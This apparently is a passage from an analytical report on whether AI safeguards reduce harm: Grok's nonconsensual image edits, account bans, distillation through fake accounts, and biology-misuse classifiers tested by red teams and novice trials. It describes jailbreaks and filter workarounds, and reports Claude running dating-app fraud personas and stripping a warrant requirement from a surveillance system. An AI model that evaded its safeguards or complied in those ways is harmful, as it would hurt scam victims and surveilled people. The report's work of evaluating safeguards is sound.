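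AI Forensics measured @Grok's output again on 13 and 14 January. The share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from 53% to below 10%, which the researchers took as a sign that X had added some safeguards. The drop came before X announced its measures. The block on 8 January could explain the early drop, but the timing does not prove that the block caused it.

A share also doesn't measure how many people were affected. AI Forensics did not report the total number of images on those two days, and Conger and colleagues say only that the paywall reduced the number significantly. The table below shows two possibilities, assuming that the 53% applied both before and during the surge and that the later share was exactly 10%.

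| Period | Images per day | In minimal attire | Count per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | 35,000 | 53% | 18,000 |
| 31 December–8 January | 489,000 | 53% | 259,000 |
| 13–14 January, if the total had not fallen | 489,000 | 10% | 49,000 |
| 13–14 January, if the total had fallen by 78% | 108,000 | 10% | 11,000 |

The 78% comes from AI Forensics' finding that verified users, most of whom pay for X, made 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%, and the number of revealing images would have been lower than before the surge. If the total had not fallen, the number of revealing images would have been nearly three times as high as before the surge, despite their much lower share.

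In March, X gave the Canadian regulator a different figure, saying its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator replied that it was unclear what total had been halved. Half of the surge's daily peak would still be a huge number, far larger than half of the December level. The figure may also understate the improvement, because X was searching harder for violations and had probably become better at finding them.

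### What else could explain the drop

A before-and-after comparison counts the effects of anything else that changed at the same time as effects of the safeguard. The paywall and the block began on the same day, so their effects are particularly hard to separate.

The paywall would have reduced the number of images, but it could have reduced the share that were revealing only if paying users asked for different things than other users did. Paying users made 22% of the earlier images. For the paywall alone to lower the share from 53% to 10%, only 10% of paying users' earlier images could have been revealing, compared with 65% of everyone else's. A gap that large is possible, since some people pay for X for professional reasons, but it would be surprising. AI Forensics could check by splitting its December sample by account type.

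Publicity may also have changed what people asked Grok for. On 3 January, Musk warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Over the next two weeks, regulators in several countries opened investigations, and X suspended some accounts. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the non-profit Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), points out that the paywall itself may deter abuse, because billing details make subscribers easier to trace.

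The surge might have faded without the restrictions. It began with Musk's joke, and jokes on social media tend to lose their appeal within weeks. Companies usually act when a problem is at its worst, so even a useless safeguard will often seem to work if the problem was already about to subside.

The measurements may have changed too. The first covered eight days over Christmas and New Year, while the second covered two days in mid-January. X was also searching the site for sexual images, and any it deleted before AI Forensics collected its sample would be missing. Deletion reduces harm, but a victim may already have seen the picture, and others may have saved it. Users could also have switched to requests the measure did not capture. Conger and colleagues found that, after X's announcement, @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

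That finding is nevertheless the best evidence that the block had an effect. People were still asking @Grok for bikini edits and it was no longer making them, so a loss of interest cannot be the whole explanation. The finding dates from the week after AI Forensics' second measurement, but xAI says a similar block was already running when that measurement was made.

Requests to @Grok are also public, which would allow a better test. AI Forensics collected 50,000 of them in the first round. A similar sample for each day of January could have shown whether people made fewer requests or @Grok complied with a smaller share of them. Fewer requests would suggest that the paywall, publicity or boredom had an effect, while a lower compliance rate would suggest that the block did.

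The block probably did not stop all the abuse. CIR collected about 1,600 requests from one hour on 7 January and found that more than half used similar or repeated wording. It argued that a filter for key phrases could therefore stop much of the abuse. But X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that users were already getting around their safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". On 9 January, the day after the block began, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to create child abuse material.

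### Grok's own app and website

The easiest alternative to @Grok was Grok's own website. When CIR visited, it required no login or payment, and a staff member was able to edit a childhood photo of themselves to show them in a bikini. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than the pictures on X. Users probably don't share a typical selection of their conversations, so the proportion of private use that was sexual can't be estimated from this sample.

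xAI says it extended the block to the app and website on 14 January. On 20 January, however, AI Forensics reported that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals, and two days later Conger and colleagues wrote that the restrictions did not cover the app or website. Either the block did not work well there or it covered much less than xAI's description suggests.

Nobody outside xAI can tell how many people moved from @Grok to the website. The company told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to estimate how many harmful deepfakes the standalone product had made, and it gave no figures on how well its measures worked there. The 53% and 10% therefore describe only the part of Grok that was easiest to observe, which users who wanted sexual images had good reason to leave.

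### What happened when a deepfake site closed

Earlier crackdowns give some idea of how often people move elsewhere. In February 2018, Reddit banned a forum for face-swapped pornography that had more than 90,000 subscribers. Many members moved to a new site, MrDeepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies used to make and spread these images.

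MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as one intervention and looked for its effects on the anonymous forum 4chan and two other sites, which they called Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

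They used a method called synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for what would have happened without the intervention. Each site has a section for deepfakes and many sections for other sexual content. A computer finds the mixture of other sections whose weekly activity best matches the deepfake section's before the intervention. The researchers then follow the same mixture afterwards:

gap in week t = actual posts in week t − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

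The weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deepfake section had 1,000 posts a week and two other sections had 1,200 and 700. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on those two sections would also give 1,000. If the two sections fell to 1,100 and 650 posts in a later week, the stand-in would be 920. If the deepfake section had 1,400 posts that week, the gap would be 480.

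This improves on a plain before-and-after comparison because anything that affects a whole site, such as a holiday or an outage, should also affect the stand-in. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the target. If the effect is real, the deepfake section should drift further from its stand-in than the other sections do from theirs, relative to how closely each pair matched beforehand.

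The data ran from November 2024 to September 2025, with 23 weeks after the House vote.

| Site and section | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 posts | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +111 newly active contributors | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 posts | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +11 newly active contributors | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 posts | 0.535 |
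| Website B, celebrities | −65 posts | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 posts | 0.100 |

Activity rose clearly in two of the sections and did not clearly fall in any. The increase on Website A equalled nearly half of the section's average weekly posts over the whole study. The 4chan result is weaker than its size suggests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted its p-value of 0.100 as significant because that was the lowest value the test could produce with only ten sections to compare. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days shortly before the vote. The 4chan section is still relevant, since 86.1% of 1,000 sampled opening posts asked for fake explicit images, often of girlfriends, classmates or colleagues.

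The timing on Website A is also a problem, because its deepfake section began to diverge from the stand-in in mid-March, more than a month before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or a British deadline for online safety checks may have contributed. Better image generators could also have increased activity in the deepfake sections but not in the others, and the stand-in would not correct for that.

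Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the crackdown mainly moved activity from one site to another, but much of the increase probably came from general growth. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. This comparison is rough, because MrDeepfakes was probably busier towards the end and a post on one site may not be equivalent to a post on another. The researchers also did not trace individual users, so they could not show that anyone moved. The study is good evidence that closing a major site did not reduce activity on these three, but much weaker evidence about what share of its users went elsewhere.

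### From a closed website to a restricted chatbot

Displacement from @Grok could be lower than from MrDeepfakes. Members of MrDeepfakes, a specialist forum, had sought out this material and often learned technical skills to make it. Many of @Grok's users were probably following a craze that required only a short reply to a post. The 14-fold surge in images suggests that ease and publicity created much of the demand, and people who joined in for a joke may not look for another tool.

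It could also be higher, because the alternatives were so easy to reach. A user who found @Grok blocked could upload the same photo to Grok's website. Ding and colleagues describe Telegram groups in which people use Grok to make intimate images, and cite reporting by the magazine WIRED that people have also used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis.

The image that a displaced user makes may do a different amount of harm. The formula for injuries averted ends in (1 − d), where d is the share displaced, so it treats a displaced image as exactly as harmful as a blocked one. If r is the harm of a displaced image relative to a blocked one, the term becomes:

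1 − d × r

Suppose that half of the blocked users moved to the website (d = 0.5). An image that stays on someone's phone can't publicly humiliate its subject, so r might be 0.4, and the block would prevent 80% of the harm from those requests. But the website's images were more explicit, and users could still post them or use them for blackmail. If r were 1.5, the block would prevent only 25% of the harm. These values are invented, and no published study of Grok measures d or r.

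### Later checks

No one seems to have published a later measurement of @Grok comparable with AI Forensics' two, and the later evidence consists mostly of examples. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. Some of the images may have dated from before the restrictions, and the dozens found could be a small remnant or a small sample of a much larger number. They show that xAI had not removed everything it had promised to prevent.

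The Canadian findings came out the same week. By then xAI had added further measures, including better detection of requests to remove clothing and a ban on free users making images in the website's image tab. The regulator welcomed the measures but concluded that X and xAI had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked. The UK investigation was still open in mid-October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

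X and xAI refused the Canadian regulator's request to suspend image generation until they could prove it was safe. They agreed to give the regulator a yearly independent audit of all three versions of Grok, with statistics on how well the safeguards work. If the auditors report the numbers of both requests and blocks, they could provide the first figures for the share of requests blocked in the private versions, though the regulator has not said whether it will publish them.

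## Usage policies enforced by account bans and licence terms

During the Grok scandal, X suspended some of the accounts involved. Most AI companies enforce their usage policies by closing the accounts of people they catch breaking them. Users are harder to discipline than a law firm's staff, because the provider may know them only by an email address and a payment card.

### How a ban could prevent harm

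A usage policy might deter someone from asking a chatbot to write messages for a romance scam, but this would leave almost no evidence, because nobody can count requests that people decided not to make. If they do ask, the provider may detect them. It can then count the accounts it caught, but not those it missed.

A provider can ban a scammer's account. The time between the first forbidden request and the ban shows how long the scammer could use the model. A new account with the same habits suggests the scammer came back.

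Finally, the provider can warn others, and the effect of a warning is easy to trace if the recipient finds the same people. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp started the investigation into a group in Cambodia. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan political campaign that the company found after OpenAI told it about banned users returning to ChatGPT.

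### What the threat reports count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on the misuse they find, and these mostly count the companies' own actions. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, which it says are only a subset of its bans. Anthropic's September 2026 report consists of case studies that the company chose because they were notable or new.

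Google also investigates break-ins for the victims. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) draws on those investigations as well as on activity in Gemini, so Google can see some of the harm as well as the requests.

None of these counts is a rate, so the 832 accounts could belong to most of the criminals using Claude or to a small fraction of them. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in a single pool, so one organisation can add thousands of bans to a total.

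An operation that Anthropic describes as "disrupted" may also have continued without Claude. In its chapter on weapons, Anthropic says the word means that it banned every account it could link to the people involved, "which shut down the whole operation". But the first case in that chapter is a group in Yemen developing guided rockets, and Anthropic has evidence that the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the rocket programme may have carried on after the ban.

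The companies make fairly modest claims about the effect of their enforcement. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". If so, a ban mostly slows them down. Anthropic (2025) called its safety measures "generally effective" without making clear how it would measure effectiveness. Google was more specific, saying it "may have prevented" a large attack by discovering an exploit that the attacker had probably developed with AI.

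Influence operations should be the easiest to stop early, because a provider can see people writing the propaganda before anyone reads it. Anthropic says it caught a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before the sites built a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted little visible interest. Anthropic also says such operations often fail to reach real people, so this one might have failed even without the ban.

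### Harm done before the ban

In other cases, the ban came after the harm. Anthropic banned people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. By then, they had taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another theft, they took data belonging to about 200 organisations through a company that supplied software to all of them.

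In one break-in, the group went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a ban the next morning would have been too late. The group also stole API keys, which are passwords that let software use a model at the key owner's expense, and used one for about three weeks. Closing the thief's own account does not disable a stolen key, and if the provider blocks the key, it also cuts off the customer who owns it.

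Another operation ran dating apps in which about three quarters of the profiles were Claude playing invented people. Users bought coins to keep talking. Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks and stayed in character even with some users who disclosed serious illness or distress. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, which probably made the fraud hard to detect.

The most lasting harm may be in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic closed the account, but the ban has no effect on the finished system because it runs on local models.

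### Where banned users go

To estimate how much harm a ban prevents, researchers would need to know how many banned users return, how many switch to another provider and how many turn to models they can download. The companies describe individual groups that came back or switched provider, but researchers can't calculate a rate from these cases.

The most detailed case involves a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts after its filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a fix for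 over-refusal. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists intended harm.

Other groups expect to lose accounts and plan for it. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind the operation to try again. OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably Russian, had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

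A single provider sees only part of an operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help in discrediting Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, which showed that the refusal had not stopped the rest of the work.

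### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is legal and common, but some developers restrict it in their terms. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and that Anthropic's terms restrict this unless the company gives permission.

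On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies used fake accounts and resellers, and switched automatically to another access route when a provider blocked one, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Anthropic published its own figures for Claude:

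| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

If these figures are right, the terms did not stop the companies, even when backed by bans, regional blocks and filters. Terms alone would presumably have done less. But this is an unusually hard test because Anthropic does not serve China, so the companies had no legitimate accounts to lose. A developer with an office in California and a large contract with Anthropic has more reason to comply, though nobody has counted how many developers do.

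The figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the dispute, and outsiders cannot check how it traced the accounts. Reuters found some independent evidence in published research. Alibaba researchers, for example, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. They published this under their own names, so they do not seem very worried about OpenAI's terms, although those terms have exceptions.

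China rejects the accusations. In July its commerce ministry said that they lacked evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026)). After the agencies' advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common practice, and accused some US companies of abusing their market position by imposing unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions (China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026)). In private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a US official quoted by Reuters.

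The charge of double standards has some merit, since American developers also build on Chinese models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). But those are open models that their makers offer to everyone. The US agencies also accept distillation as a legitimate technique. They object to the fake accounts and the evasion of controls (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). The ministry did not address the alleged fake accounts in either statement.

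Most of the damage from distillation is commercial, so the dispute is better evidence about compliance than about harm to people. Anthropic argues that a distilled model can gain dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. A more immediate harm is to privacy. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their customers' conversations into Claude, some of which included names, contact details or working passwords.

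Stricter enforcement could also hurt innocent customers. The agencies suggest that providers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, without telling them. As The Next Web points out, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Licences for models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model computes with, so anyone can run it on their own computer. The licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see what people ask the model and has no account to close. The developer can still sue someone who breaks the licence, if it finds out.

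In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how 17 such models answer dangerous requests. Researchers gave each model ten prompts ten times, producing 1,700 responses. They judged 68% of the answers about untraceable guns and silencers harmful. The figure was 44% when the prompt asked for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops, and 14% when it asked for Holocaust denial material.

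The scoring was crude because software searched the answers for words such as "weapon" and "bomb", which could appear in a warning as easily as in instructions. The researchers also reviewed answers by hand, but acknowledge that they may have misclassified some. Nearly all the addresses that Google's Gemma-3 supplied were wrong, so an attacker could not have used them, but they still show that the model did not refuse to answer.

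Closed models do not always give fewer harmful answers than open ones. Of the two closed models in the test, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers, but GPT-5 gave them 26% of the time, compared with 5% for Meta's open Llama-3.1. ADL thinks GPT-5 may have done worse partly because OpenAI designed it to give partial answers where GPT-4o would refuse. The advantage of a closed model is that its provider can notice someone asking about synagogues and gun shops, and can act on it.

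ADL measured how models respond, which depends mainly on their training. The test cannot show whether the licences deter anyone, because the researchers were posing as malicious users. People can also retrain a downloaded model to refuse less, so these results may understate what a determined user could get from it.

### Do bans raise costs or only move the activity?

The best evidence that bans make access harder is the trouble people take to avoid them. Lawfare describes middlemen who create fake identity documents for Chinese users and sometimes travel to low-income countries to recruit real people to pass in-person checks. Criminals also steal access to commercial models even though they could download others free, so they must find the commercial models more useful, and losing access should hurt them. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach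 an unreleased Claude model.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they considered less protected. This is evidence both for and against the claim that safeguards reduce harm, since they protected one model but the activity moved to two others.

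Resellers also make evasion cheaper by spreading its cost across many customers. Lawfare lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among these customers, so a criminal who uses the same service pays only a small part of the cost.

A ban costs the user more per exchange the sooner it comes. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one of Zhipu's extraction campaigns, which used 273 accounts, or about 2,800 exchanges per account. At an invented price of $10 per account, replacing each one would add about a third of a cent to every exchange. If Anthropic had closed each account after 28 exchanges, the added cost would have been about 36 cents per exchange. That might deter a small-time scammer, but perhaps not a large company or an intelligence service.

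These observations would help to tell the two explanations apart:

| After a wave of bans | If bans raise costs | If bans only move the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Price of access through resellers | Rises | Barely changes |
| Banned groups that reappear at any provider | Few, after long gaps | Most, within days |
| Models those groups use next | Less useful ones | Equally useful ones |
| New victims of those groups | Fewer | About as many |

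The companies already exchange tips, so they could also match banned groups across their services and publish how many reappear within, say, 90 days. A low figure could mean either that the groups had given up or that they had learned to avoid detection.

Counting victims avoids that problem, and it also captures harm by people who have switched to downloadable models, whose use no provider can see. Victims would be easiest to count for groups like ShinyHunters, which sometimes post stolen data publicly to pressure them. Researchers could count the group's new victims in the months before and after a ban, although an arrest or a newly discovered software flaw in the same period could also change the number.

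## Filters against biological misuse: red-team results and trials with novices

AI companies' strictest filters are meant to prevent someone with no training from using a model to make a biological weapon. Such an attack would be extremely rare and could kill a huge number of people. Researchers therefore cannot wait for enough cases to compare the number of victims before and after a safeguard, as they can for frequent crimes, or randomly assign people to attempt an attack.

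Researchers therefore measure two earlier steps toward harm. Red teams test how hard it is to get dangerous answers from a protected model, and trials with novices test how much a model's answers help them. A filter prevents little harm if anyone can defeat it in minutes or if the answers it blocks would be useless to a novice.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. They reason that a novice needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so getting an occasional answer is not much use.

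The "constitution" lists in ordinary language the content the filters should allow or block. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone buy restricted chemicals is not. A language model uses the list to write many harmful and harmless examples, and the team trains the filters on them. One filter reads the user's prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score gets too high. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

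Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answered with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's.

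The prototype also refused far more legitimate requests than later versions, so the team built a more practical version and tested it on a stored set of attacks. It refused more than 95% of them, while the same model without filters refused 14%. The filters therefore stopped about 94% of the 86% that would otherwise have got through. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

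These results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the overcautious prototype, but the modest drawbacks were measured in another version, which had undergone only automated evaluation.

### The successor

Further testing found weaknesses in the first design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. To save money, the final version starts with a very cheap check of the numbers the model computes as it writes, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic on to a second, more expensive filter.

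Testers now had eight target questions. The researchers called a weakness high-risk if it let testers get answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
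| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. The person who found its one high-risk weakness needed 30 hours, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

Testers found one weakness in the final version, but that count is too small to tell whether it is the strongest. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Across the three newer systems, they found 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier design's rate. This is better evidence that reading questions and answers together helps, although the systems protected different models and the team changed the questions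 and payments between rounds.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the Cunningham team's own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design.

The paid testers were also not the most capable attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A public product is also exposed to many more people. If testers find one high-risk weakness per 1,736 hours, 1,000 people who each spend ten hours would find about six.

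However, attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. A novice who obtained answers this way might not notice the errors. But the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### How long experts need

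Anthropic was testing its own product. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers outside tests of many companies' models. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement". That is a large increase, but seven hours is still only a working day for an expert. The comparison also covers only two models, and the institute found that protection varies between companies.

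The improvement is limited to certain subjects. Davies reports that experts needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Strong results on biological weapons are therefore little reassurance about chatbot harms that affect more people, such as bad advice to someone in crisis.

More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in safeguards. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

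### Novices answering questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models helped 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. "Dual-use" means useful for both legitimate research and weapons, and "in silico" means on a computer. Some participants could use the internet and several models from mid-2025, and others could use only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

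The researchers report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in accuracy. The share of correct answers was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.4 times as high. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

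The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, while the novices using them scored 25%. As in the Oxford trial of medical advice, people didn't get as much out of the models as they could have.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect in written work. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet.

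### Which safeguards Zhang's participants faced

Zhang and colleagues' best-known safeguard result is that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information. The researchers had a language model search participants' written notes for complaints about refusals or safety filters, and 89.6% of participants had none. Scale Labs, part of the company that led the study, says that participants "reported" having little difficulty, but the instructions for the notes did not ask about safeguards. They asked when people felt stuck and when a model was unhelpful. Someone who met a refusal and switched to another model might not have mentioned it.

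The percentages in this part of the paper also fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of participants, so some people were probably counted more than once. The 10.4% who did complain would then be 8 of those 77.

Participants used the models through Scale's own platform. The models' refusal training was clearly active, because two of the four models that the researchers tested without human users refused most or all of the prompts in one virology task. It is less clear which separate filters were running. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stricter safeguards, became available halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

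The 89.6% is therefore mainly evidence about models' ordinary refusals in mid-2025 and provides little evidence about constitutional classifiers. Also, many of the test questions were about general laboratory problems, which a filter that targets weapons might be right to allow.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran their test in a laboratory instead of on a computer. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use the internet alone or the internet with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks, such as growing cells, that together simulate the work of producing a virus. They had no instructor, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

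Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Models may still have helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no effect and a substantial one.

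The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect on the main outcome. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Both trials used models from mid-2025, so the difference between their results probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. Zhang's participants had to choose or write an answer, while Hong's had to handle equipment and recognise when something had gone wrong. Both groups in Hong's laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

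### How uplift limits what a filter can avert

The models in Hong's trial ran with their safety filters off. The trial therefore estimates how much help a perfect filter could take away. If u is the chance of success with an unfiltered model divided by the chance with other resources, then:

largest share of successes a filter can avert = 1 − 1 ÷ u

If u = 2, for example, half of the people who succeed with the model would have succeeded without it, so even a perfect filter would prevent only half of these successes. In the formula for injuries averted, 1 ÷ u replaces d, the share of blocked people who find what they need elsewhere.

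| Estimate | u | Most a filter could avert |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task | 1.42 | 30% |
| Upper end of their interval | 2.62 | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues, questions on a computer | 3.4 | 71% |

At Hong's middle estimate, a filter that stops 94% of attacks would prevent about 28% of successes. At the lower end of the interval, models make people slightly less successful, so a filter would prevent no successes. Nobody knows how success at these training tasks translates into biological attacks.

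A small benefit at each step could compound over a long project. Five steps at 1.42 each would multiply the chance of success almost sixfold if the gains were independent. However, Hong and colleagues' estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, which is some evidence against such rapid growth. A model might also increase the number of people who try, but Hong and colleagues could not measure this because they recruited and paid their participants.

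### Why mid-2025 results do not settle the matter

The models in both trials are now about a year and a half old. In the laboratory, they often gave wrong genetic sequences and suggested the wrong materials, which held people back in one of the core tasks. A newer model that makes fewer of these errors could remove that obstacle. Users are also becoming more skilled, whereas two fifths of the participants who had access to models in Hong's trial never uploaded a picture, even though many of their problems were visual.

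Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because specialised biology tools have improved since the trial. There is already some contrary evidence from the UK institute's internal studies, which found that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they have a model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But success alone doesn't establish uplift, since some of Hong's participants succeeded with only the internet.

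The trials also did not measure uplift for trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. The small uplift in Hong's trial therefore casts doubt on whether filters on mid-2025 models prevented much harm by novices, but it is a poor reason to remove filters from current models.

### From red-team hours to risk

Clymer and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Experts estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how long each would persist, and how the chance of success grows with the hours spent. Red-team results then show how many extra hours the safeguards add:

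chance with protected model after (t + e) hours = chance with unprotected model after t hours

Here t is the time spent on useful work, and e is the time spent getting past the safeguards to obtain the answers needed for that work. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the time needed to replace a banned account.

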